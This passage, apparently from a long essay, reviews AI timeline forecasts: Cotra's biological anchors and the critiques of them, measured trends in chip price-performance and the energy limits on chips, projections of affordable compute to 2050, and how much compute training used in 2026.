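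The 2015 test is the relevant one for AI that nobody has built. It supports Yudkowsky's view that old methods may never produce it, so the forecast depends on new algorithms arriving by the time the hardware does. Past progress gives some reason to expect that, and Cotra's model assumes it. Jacob Cannell agreed that Moravec deserved better treatment, but also thought Cotra had spread her probability over too many anchors with too little basis in engineering.

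Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy made a more modest case for Cotra's method. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, he called it the best available way to make a best guess, and in a follow-up for sceptics he presented it as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. Scott Alexander reviewed the method on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in 2022 and took neither side. His review, *Biological Anchors*, adapted Yudkowsky's subtitle and called the method "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work".

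### A much larger estimate of the brain

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, made the opposite criticism. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), they estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. They were answering an Open Philanthropy essay contest question about AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They took human cost to be $25 an hour.

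They estimated that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expected it to improve by no more than about a hundredfold within 15 years, because chips were close to known physical limits on energy use. That would leave a thousandfold gap, so an AI would be cheap enough only if it needed less than about a thousandth of the computing they attributed to the brain. They thought this possible because their estimate of the computing an AI needs was uncertain by a factor of 10,000 in either direction. They put the chance of reaching $25 an hour by 2043 at 16 per cent.

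There would be no gap under Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵, so the two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about whether hardware was a limit in 2023, even for running a finished system. The higher estimate is close to the upper limit from Carlsmith's energy argument, and he had thought it less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

But the size of the brain estimate is not the main reason for their famous result. They multiplied the chances of ten events, each conditional on the ones before:

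0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.004

The first two factors are the chances of inventing the algorithms and of finding a way to train them faster than people learn. The third, 0.16, is the chance that running costs fall far enough. The next two are the chances of getting cheap robots and enough chips and power, and the last five are the chances of avoiding delays from regulation, caution prompted by AI, war, pandemics and economic depression. If running costs were certain to fall far enough, the overall estimate would still be only 2.5 per cent.

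Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number. They defended the method by saying that every step was necessary and that each probability assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. They also set a stricter standard than Cotra's revised one. Theirs included physical work, which needs robots, and large-scale use, whereas by 2022 Cotra was asking mainly about AI that could speed up AI research.

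### Which assumptions failed

By 2026 there were five years of data to compare with Cotra's assumptions. Alexander made the comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later model by Tom Davidson. Davidson's 2023 model added AI's own contribution to AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Cotra and Davidson had been roughly right about how fast spending would grow and how fast computing would get cheaper. They had left out a third source of growth, longer training runs. Their largest error was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30 per cent a year, when Epoch AI's data showed it tripling every year. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 65.

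Cotra had based her estimate mainly on one study of image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that between 2012 and 2019 the computing needed to match an early program called AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two or three years, reasoning that researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear tests. But halving every 16 months is an improvement of only 68 per cent a year, so most of the error would have remained even if she had used that rate. By 2019 matching AlexNet was an easy task, and later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard ones.

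Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this early and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Hobbhahn also expected faster progress than she did, and criticised her for treating such an uncertain rate as a single fixed number. Because growth compounds for thirty years in the model, using a fixed rate made her range of dates too narrow.

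Cotra and Davidson expected effective computing, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Alexander put the increase needed from 2020 at about twelve powers of ten, which would take almost 22 years at the expected rate and less than 12 at the measured rate. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the estimated date for AGI became 2030.

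People argued over the anchors, but according to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast. Alexander also thought that events had ruled out the anchor with a horizon of seconds, because AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, and in early 2026 were approaching tasks that take a day, but were not yet AGI.

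That argument mixes up two kinds of horizon. Alexander was using measurements by METR, an organisation that tests the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to judge a change to the model during training. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do hours of work, which is, if anything, evidence that training with short horizons can produce more capable models than she expected.

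Alexander judged Yudkowsky partly right. The new method Yudkowsky had expected had not appeared, and progress since 2020 had come mostly from more computing power and steady improvements to existing methods. But Yudkowsky had also reasoned that AI would arrive before 2050 if either existing methods succeeded early or somebody found better ones, and by 2026 the first looked likely.

Nearly all the known errors in Cotra's forecast made her dates too late. She assumed algorithms would improve too slowly, started with too low a figure for FLOP per dollar, and left out growth in training time. Her high bar for transformative AI also made the dates later. The Chinchilla result is the main exception, if it counts as one.

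Later forecasters kept Cotra's idea of measuring progress in effective computing power but looked for a better way to set the target. A 2026 update to the AI Futures Project's forecasts describes a model that predicts when an AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates the computing power required from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, without using an estimate of the brain's computing power.

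## What hardware did, and whether the trend can last to 2050

Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, and that has held up well. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the computing that a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. That is much slower than the yearly doubling Moravec saw in the late 1990s, and Kurzweil had expected the pace to keep rising. The recent pace has also depended on people switching to a different kind of chip.

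### From faster chips to parallel ones

A fast desktop processor ran at about 300 million cycles a second in 1997 and 3.8 billion in late 2004. Twenty years later, the fastest reached only about 6 billion. Until the mid-2000s, engineers lowered a chip's voltage whenever they shrank its transistors, the switches that do the computing. The smaller transistors used less power and could switch faster without making the chip hotter. Eventually, lower voltages made transistors leak current when they were supposed to be off, so voltages stopped falling much. After that, running a chip faster made it overheat.

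Energy efficiency slowed too. The number of operations per joule had doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, but after 2000 it doubled only every 2.7 years, as Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu report in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all present chips.)

Chipmakers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they used the extra ones to do more calculations at once. Graphics processors already worked this way, because they have to compute millions of points in an image. They turned out to suit neural networks, which repeat the same multiplications and additions over large tables of numbers.

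TOP500 lists the 2004 version of System X, the Virginia Tech cluster that Moravec mentioned, with 2,200 processors at 2.3 billion cycles a second. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090*, a consumer graphics card from 2025, runs at up to 2.41 billion, which is hardly faster. But the card has 21,760 simple arithmetic units, called cores, and each can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle:

21,760 cores × 2 operations × 2.41 × 10⁹ cycles per second = 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

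A sixteen-core desktop processor from 2024 reaches only about 5 × 10¹² operations per second on the same kind of arithmetic. So the fast trend continued mainly for work that can be split into many similar pieces. A program that does the brain's job might well split up this way, because neurons all work at once. But the computers on Moravec's chart could run any program at their rated speed.

### One pair of chips, three growth rates

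The measured rate of progress also depends on the precision of the numbers used in the calculations. A 32-bit number can take over four billion values and a 4-bit number only sixteen, but neural networks work surprisingly well with less precise numbers. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs smaller circuits and moves less data. In a 2023 study of 47 AI chips, Epoch AI found that, compared with their speed at 32 bits, chips with special circuits for short numbers ran on average 8 times faster at 16 bits, 13 times faster at 8 bits and 18 times faster at 4 bits.

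To separate this gain from other progress, Epoch AI now counts bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long has the same score. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 has about 200 times the performance of its P100 of 2016, at 5.5 times the price after inflation. Other ways of counting give very different results for the same two chips.

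| What counts as performance | GB300's gain per dollar over the P100 | Doubling time over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations | About 1.6 times | 14 years |
| Bit-operations | 37 times | 1.7 years |
| Operations at each chip's shortest number format | About 150 times | 1.2 years |

32-bit performance per dollar has improved so slowly because Nvidia has given most of the new circuitry to arithmetic on shorter numbers. Its top consumer cards, the RTX 4090 of 2022 and the RTX 5090 of 2025, both offered about 5 × 10¹⁰ 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar at launch, which means no improvement in more than two years. Our World in Data charts 32-bit speed in *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) and warns that the real performance of AI chips may be higher.

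Short numbers are probably precise enough for a brain-equivalent computer. Ho and colleagues chose 4-bit arithmetic for their calculation partly because it is in line with estimates of the brain's precision. But the gain from shortening numbers can't be repeated, because common AI formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. The bit-operation rate is the best of the three for a forecast to 2050 because it excludes this gain.

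Epoch AI's newest series applies this measure to total spending on 24 kinds of AI chip. Performance per dollar rose 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, again doubling every 1.7 years, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Three years is a short period, and growth was uneven enough that the estimate depends heavily on the dates chosen. Growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 per cent as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

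AI Impacts found in 2017 that the computing power per dollar of the cheapest graphics processors was taking 10 to 16 years to grow tenfold. Using more and better data, Epoch AI later found that tenfold growth took 8.2 years for graphics processors in general, a doubling every 2.46 years, and 6.9 years for those used in machine learning.

### What the price includes

These rates are based on the purchase price of the chip alone. Epoch AI notes that this leaves out the substantial cost of servers, networks and buildings, and Our World in Data's figures also exclude electricity and cooling. A renter pays for all of these and for the owner's profit. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI used rental prices for chips that nobody sold and assumed that 40 per cent of the rent was profit.

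Profit margins also distort comparisons between chips. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 2.5 times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Part of that advantage exists because Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay for Nvidia's large margin.

Prices can also rise while the technology improves. The RTX 5090 cost $1,999 at launch, but in 2026 the lowest American listing was $3,899, according to Digital Citizen's *GPU Prices Remain Under Pressure* (2026). The Next Web found one premium version at $4,982 and reported that manufacturers blamed a shortage of memory chips. AI data centres were buying much of the supply. The increase from $1,999 to $3,899 cancels nearly a doubling in performance per dollar, or more than two years of progress at the usual rate. Shortages affect a series based on rental prices even more, because the rent on an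 old chip can rise too.

### Real machines and brain estimates

Forecasters' estimates of brain-equivalent computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. Moravec used 10¹³ in 1988 and 10¹⁴ in 1998. Carlsmith's central figure is 10¹⁵, Kurzweil's is 10¹⁶ and Bostrom's upper bound is 10¹⁷. Sandberg and Bostrom gave 10¹⁸ for level 4, the emulation of spiking neurons.

| Machine | Year | Price | Speed | Highest brain figure reached |
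|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X, Virginia Tech | 2004 | About $5.8 million | 1.2 × 10¹³ measured, 64-bit | 10¹³ |
| Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti | 2017 | $699 | 1.1 × 10¹³, 32-bit | 10¹³ |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | About $30,000 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16-bit; 2 × 10¹⁵ at 8-bit | 10¹⁵ (1 per cent short at 16-bit) |
| El Capitan supercomputer | 2024 | About $600 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ measured, 64-bit | 10¹⁸ |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 2025 | $1,999 | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ at 32-bit; 3.4 × 10¹⁵ at 4-bit | 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ |
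| Nvidia GB300 | 2025 | About $42,000 | 8 × 10¹³ at 32-bit; 1.5 × 10¹⁶ at 4-bit | 10¹³ or 10¹⁶ |
| $1 million of average AI chips | Late 2025 | $1 million | 9 × 10¹⁶ at 16-bit; 3.5 × 10¹⁷ at 4-bit | 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁷ |

The price of System X is $5.2 million for the original cluster plus about $600,000 for the 2004 rebuild (AppleInsider, *Virginia Tech's System X achieves 12.25 teraflops*, 2004). Nvidia's next accelerator, Rubin, enters volume production in 2026 and performs about 5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second (Sharma, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, 2026). That speed and the RTX 5090's 4-bit speed assume that the chip can skip many calculations involving zeros.

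Most of these speeds are theoretical peaks. System X achieved 61 per cent of its peak on the standard supercomputer test. Epoch AI's 2023 study gives 20 to 70 per cent of peak as typical for AI training and 5 to 20 per cent for common supercomputer work. A brain emulation might be closer to common supercomputer work, so a machine whose peak speed barely reaches a figure in the table could be ten times too slow in practice.

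Comparing these speeds with Moravec's MIPS needs even more care. The RTX 5090's multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP but is a single instruction, so the card's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s amounts to 5 × 10¹³ instructions a second. Its cores also share instructions in groups of 32, so it carries out only about 1.6 × 10¹² separate instructions a second, a sixtieth of Moravec's 10¹⁴. Grace's conversion instead makes Moravec's figure equal to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which the card exceeds threefold. Counting each FLOP as an instruction seems fair for a job like the retina's, which repeats the same simple operation at a million points, but it would be far too generous for a program that does something different at every step.

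### How the dates turned out

| Forecast | Target | Date given | Machine that reached it or came closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ for $10 million | Before 2010 | System X, 2003: 1.03 × 10¹³ for $5.2 million |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ for $1,000 | By 2030 | GTX 1080 Ti, 2017: 1.1 × 10¹³ for $699 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | 2020s | RTX 5090, 2025: 1.05 × 10¹⁴ for $1,999 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ on a leading supercomputer | 2015 or 2024 | Fugaku, 2020: 4.2 × 10¹⁷ for about $1 billion |
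| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | 2023 | RTX 4090, 2022: 1.3 × 10¹⁵ at 8-bit for $1,599 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, faster trend | 10¹⁸ for $1 million | 2026 (recalculated) | AI chips, late 2025: 0.9 to 3.5 × 10¹⁷ for $1 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, slower trend | 10¹⁸ for $1 million | 2042 | As above, with 16 years left |

Moravec's forecast held up remarkably well. His $1,000 in 1998 had the buying power of about $1,950 in early 2025, close to the launch price of the RTX 5090. That card has a million times the computing power of a 1997 personal computer, which ran at about 100 MIPS. This amounts to one doubling every 17 months for 28 years. He needed some luck, because ordinary processors would have missed the target. The move to graphics chips made up for clock speeds no longer rising.

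His forecast would have failed on memory, though. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of the 10¹⁴ bytes he attributed to the brain. Reaching the full amount would take about 3,000 of these cards, which would cost about $6 million at the launch price. Slower kinds of memory cost far less, but they make the processor wait longer for data.

Bostrom's forecast succeeded partly because budgets grew. He had in mind machines costing tens of millions of dollars, and Fugaku cost about $1 billion. Sandberg and Bostrom also confused speed with price-performance in the faster of their two trends, and hardware has already fallen behind it. A million dollars of AI chips would still have to be three to eleven times faster to reach 10¹⁸. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 2.5 years, a million dollars will buy that speed at 16-bit precision in about 2034, eight years ahead of the slower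 trend.

Kurzweil's $1,000 of 2005 was worth around $1,550 by 2023, so the RTX 4090 is a fair test of his forecast. The card was nearly eight times too slow, even with 8-bit numbers. He had assumed that a dollar would buy at least a hundred times as many neural-network calculations as ordinary ones, but on this card it bought only about sixteen times as many. That assumption accounts for most of his error, and the general trend in computing was close to what his forecast required.

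### The memory problem gets worse

Epoch AI's 2023 study found that the speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, while their memory capacity took 4 years to double and their memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from memory each second, took 4.1. At these rates, the number of operations a chip must do per byte it reads to run at full speed doubles about every five years. By 2050 it would be about 24 times higher than in 2026.

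Chips compensate for slow memory access by using each number many times after fetching it. This works for a language model serving thousands of people at once, but it would work badly for a single simulated brain. Carlsmith estimates that most synapses carry at most about one signal a second, so the computer would use a synapse's value only once each time it fetched it.

Recent chips have improved faster than the old rate. Sharma puts Rubin's memory bandwidth at about 22 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for the B200 of 2024. Epoch AI reports in *AI chips* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and communication between chips. These are totals for all chips, so they don't show how the price changed, but they suggest that manufacturers now give priority to improving memory.

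### How small transistors can get

Names for chip generations, such as "3 nanometre", no longer describe the size of anything on the chip. On a 3-nanometre chip, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, so each occupies, on average, a square about 100 nanometres on a side.

Ho and colleagues cite an industry roadmap that projects the gate spacing will shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037, which would allow just 1.6 times as many transistors in the same area. More basic physical arguments suggest that transistors could shrink to between 2.5 and 15 nanometres wide. Spacing that small would let a chip hold between 10 and 370 times as many. Doubling every 2.5 years until 2050 requires a nearly 800-fold improvement, so even the smallest conceivable transistors would not be enough without better designs or cheaper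 manufacturing.

### The energy limit of present chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient chips can become if engineers keep the basic design. A chip uses energy mainly to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them, so the energy for one operation is:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of transistors that switch, each charging one wire. C is a wire's capacitance per metre (how much charge it takes to raise its voltage), L is its average length and V is the voltage. None of the ideal values is known exactly. For instance, N could be anywhere from 30 to 3,000 for a 4-bit operation, and V from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. So the researchers drew values at random from such ranges, as Sandberg had done for brain emulation, and got a distribution of limits.

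The central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The energy for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number's length, so a 16-bit operation uses sixteen times as much energy and the limit falls to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Present technology can therefore improve on the H100 about 200-fold, with a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold at one standard deviation either way.

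If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years from the H100's release in 2022, chips would complete the 200-fold gain and reach the limit in about 2043. The ends of the range give 2037 and 2049, so on this estimate the efficiency trend probably stops before 2050.

The true limit could be closer, because the calculation covers only the wires inside the arithmetic circuits and leaves out the energy used to read data from memory. According to Ho and colleagues' figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 trillionths of a joule, while reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 trillionths. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses some 500 times as much energy as calculating with it.

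### The Landauer limit at room temperature

The Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit, is much further away. It depends only on the temperature, and at 300 kelvin, or 27 degrees Celsius, it is:

k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. One joule is enough to erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, the figure Sharma also gives. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit because they left out the factor ln 2, but this makes little difference to their result.)

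An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, 250 million times the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit. Engineers can't close most of that gap. A 16-bit multiplier has roughly 4,800 transistors, and if each erases a bit, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 50,000. A transistor also needs 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to hold a bit reliably at room temperature, which leaves a factor of 500 to 5,000. Charging the wires takes energy too, which reduces the practical gap to a factor of a few hundred.

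### Electricity and factories

Electricity is still a small part of what computing costs. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100, at an assumed price of $30,000, uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years at full power, at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. If energy efficiency stopped improving at the H100's level, even free chips would cut the total cost only elevenfold, from $33,000 to $3,000.

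The efficiency limit matters much more for the higher brain estimates. On ideal 16-bit chips, a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need 3.4 watts, less than the brain's 20. At 10¹⁸ it would need 3.4 kilowatts, or 34 cents' worth of electricity an hour. Level 5 of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, at 10²², would need 34 megawatts, or $3,400 worth of electricity an hour. Level 6, at 10²⁵, would need 34 gigawatts to run one brain. All the world's AI data centres had a combined capacity of tens of gigawatts in late 2025.

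Power is a more immediate problem for large projects. The leading AI supercomputer's power needs have doubled every year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and xAI's Colossus needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025. Five more doublings would bring the leading machine to nearly 10 gigawatts in 2030, about as much as ten large nuclear reactors produce. A shortage on that scale would restrict training and the number of copies somebody could run, but it would hardly affect whether one person could afford one brain-equivalent machine.

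The cost of chip factories might end the trend before physical limits do. In 1996 commentators worried that a chip factory cost a billion dollars, and one now costs around $20 billion. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest features. Each new generation needs a larger investment, which pays off only if sales keep growing. Sales are now growing very fast, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubling about every nine months. If sales levelled off, chipmakers could be unable to fund the next generation of factories even though smaller transistors were still physically possible.

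### Ways round the limits

More specialised chips could save some energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 has about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as the arithmetic strictly needs, because the extra ones make the chip flexible. Removing all the extra transistors would be worth a little over three doublings, or about eight years of progress, but engineers can do it only once. They would also be relying on AI programs to keep using the same operations.

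Chipmakers can stack circuits in layers, as they already do with the fastest memory. Stacking shortens the wires, which reduces the energy needed to move data. It does less to lower the price of arithmetic, because every layer costs money to make and heat from the inner layers has to escape through the outer ones.

Reversible computing could get around the energy limit, because Landauer's minimum applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to undo each step, so it can recover most of the energy stored in its transistors instead of releasing it as heat. Ho and colleagues excluded such circuits because they would require a substantial redesign. The circuits also save the most energy when they run slowly, so a buyer needs more of them to get the same speed. While chips cost ten times as much as their electricity, the extra chips would cost more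 than the energy savings are worth, but that could change if chips get cheap enough.

Larger budgets can make up for slower hardware progress for a while. The hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer has risen 1.9-fold a year and reached about $7 billion with Colossus. If it kept rising at that rate, one machine would cost more than the world's yearly output by about 2040, so this growth has to slow well before 2050. Larger budgets also can't help meet Moravec's forecast, which is for a computer costing $1,000.

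People who expect the trend to continue can point to many failed predictions of its end, including those Moravec dismissed in 1998. In the early 2000s an industry roadmap projected that leakage would soon account for most of a chip's power. Engineers then adopted a transistor with a raised fin, which cut leakage by orders of magnitude. In 2005 another researcher expected the technology of the day to reach at most about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. Sharma puts El Capitan at 59 billion, though that machine uses much newer transistors.

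This record is a good reason to doubt anyone who says that progress will end within five years, but it is weaker evidence about 2050. The warnings about heat were partly right, since clock speeds stopped rising and efficiency gains slowed. Earlier pessimists usually pointed to a difficulty that engineers had not yet solved, while Ho and colleagues calculated the minimum energy that the present design can use. Engineers would have to abandon part of that design to get past the limit.

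### Three projections to 2050

The projections below start from the AI chips sold in late 2025, which averaged 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, or about 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar at 16-bit precision. The projections cover 24 years, use 2025 dollars and count only the cost of the chips. Price-performance doubles every 2.5 years in the continued trend and every five years in the slowed trend. In the stalled trend, it improves at its present rate until 2030 and then stops improving.

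| Trend | Total gain by 2050 | $1,000 buys | $1 million buys | $1 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | 780-fold | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 7 × 10²² |
| Slowed | 28-fold | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Stalled | 3-fold | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10²⁰ |

If the trend continues, a $1,000 machine in 2050 would be powerful enough to meet the estimates of Moravec, Carlsmith and Kurzweil, but would fall just short of Bostrom's 10¹⁷. A million dollars of hardware would be enough for level 4, even at the 10¹⁹ that Sandberg and Bostrom's inputs actually give, and a billion dollars' worth would be enough for level 5. This projection is compatible with the middle estimate of the energy limit. On ideal chips, the $1,000 machine would draw about 240 watts and use about $1,000 of electricity in five years, so electricity would be half of the total cost, up from a tenth today.

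If computing performance per dollar kept doubling every 1.7 years, as it has recently, $1,000 would buy about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2050. But even ideal chips running at that speed would use more than $23,000 of electricity in five years, so electricity would make up nearly all of the cost. The full cost of computing therefore cannot keep falling at the recent rate until 2050 without reversible circuits, lower-precision numbers or much cheaper power.

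On the slowed trend, $1,000 still buys enough computing power to match Moravec's and Carlsmith's estimates, but not Kurzweil's. A million dollars buys the 10¹⁸ printed for level 4, but not the corrected figure of 10¹⁹. A billion dollars is enough for the 10²⁰ to 10²¹ that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attributed to the brain, but not for level 5.

Even on the stalled trend, $1,000 buys enough computing power to meet Moravec's estimate in 2050, and $1 million buys enough for Bostrom's. In 2025, $1 million already bought enough for Carlsmith's and Kurzweil's. For anyone who accepts those lower estimates, the trend mainly affects the machine's price. It matters most to someone who thinks a brain-equivalent system needs between 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP/s. No trend in the table brings level 6 within a $1 billion budget by 2050.

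*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) extends trends in the world's total supply of AI chips over the same period. Shiller expects there could be billions of digital minds by 2050, meaning AI systems with traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and flexible intelligence. Shiller thinks computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on their number and that consumer demand would matter more.

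All three projections are for running a finished system, not training one. If the trend continues, a billion dollars of chips working at full speed for four months in 2050 could perform about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That exceeds the 10²⁸ FLOP in Cotra's lifetime anchor but is less than a hundredth of the amount in her short-horizon anchor, though better algorithms could make up the difference.

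## What has limited AI since 2023

AI has improved very quickly since 2023, but the companies building it want more computing than ever. By Carlsmith's and Kurzweil's estimates, these companies could easily afford brain-equivalent machines by late 2025. If such machines were all AI needed, hardware should have stopped limiting it by then.

METR measures this improvement with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. It doubled nearly five times in twenty months, while the computing power that a dollar buys roughly doubled at best.

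### Training runs measured in childhoods

At Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP while growing up. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

How many childhoods fit into 10²⁶ FLOP depends on the brain estimate:

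| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | One childhood (10⁹ seconds) | Childhoods in 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 100 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10 |
| Bostrom, upper bound | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Roadmap, level 4 | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁷ | 0.1 |
| Roadmap, level 5 | 10²² | 10³¹ | 0.00001 |

If Carlsmith's estimate is right, producing a program that can do a day's skilled programming took at most a hundred times the computation a brain performs during childhood. If a brain needs the 10²² FLOP/s of level 5, producing the same program took less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation in one childhood, and the brain's total would be a very poor guide to how much computation intellectual work requires.

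Cotra's targets were higher, but she stated them for 2020 methods. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as Epoch AI's older data suggested, 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020, which exceeds her lifetime anchor of 10²⁸. If they became six times as efficient every year, it is equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰, a twentieth of her short-horizon median. The models of 2026 have not changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which was her original standard, so passing the lifetime anchor was not enough to meet it. They are much closer to her 2022 standard of automating most AI research.

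A single Nvidia H100, which roughly matches Carlsmith's figure for the brain, would take more than 3,000 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. To finish in four months at 40 per cent of peak speed, a developer needs about 25,000 of these chips, which together cost about $750 million.

Anthropic's figure covers all stages of training, as backslashN (2026) noted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figure applies only to "most" models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more. The figure is also weak evidence of how much compute other companies use. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks that outsiders generally overestimate Claude's training compute and that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he cannot see their data.

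Anthropic seems to have expected larger training runs. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the company said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. A year later, most of its newer models were still below 10²⁶ FLOP, though they were far more capable than Sonnet 3.7.

### Gains without better pretraining

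Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how inaccurate its predictions are. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely.

Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses back to 2023, shortly after OpenAI published its own. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, compares the losses with each model's score on an index that combines many tests. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either, with a loss of 0.876, but its score of 137 was lower than o3's.

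The same pattern lasted for years at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were almost three years apart but differed little in pretraining. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and from reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces after GPT-4, which may distort the comparison, but that change can't explain the rise from GPT-4o to o3.

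Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. The best score on Epoch's own index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after that date as in the two years before.

These gains came partly from software, since a new method produced much better results from models that predicted text no better than before. But reinforcement learning and long answers both use a lot of computing. The new method gave companies another profitable way to use hardware, and it might have been useless on 2010 hardware.

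### How to measure better algorithms

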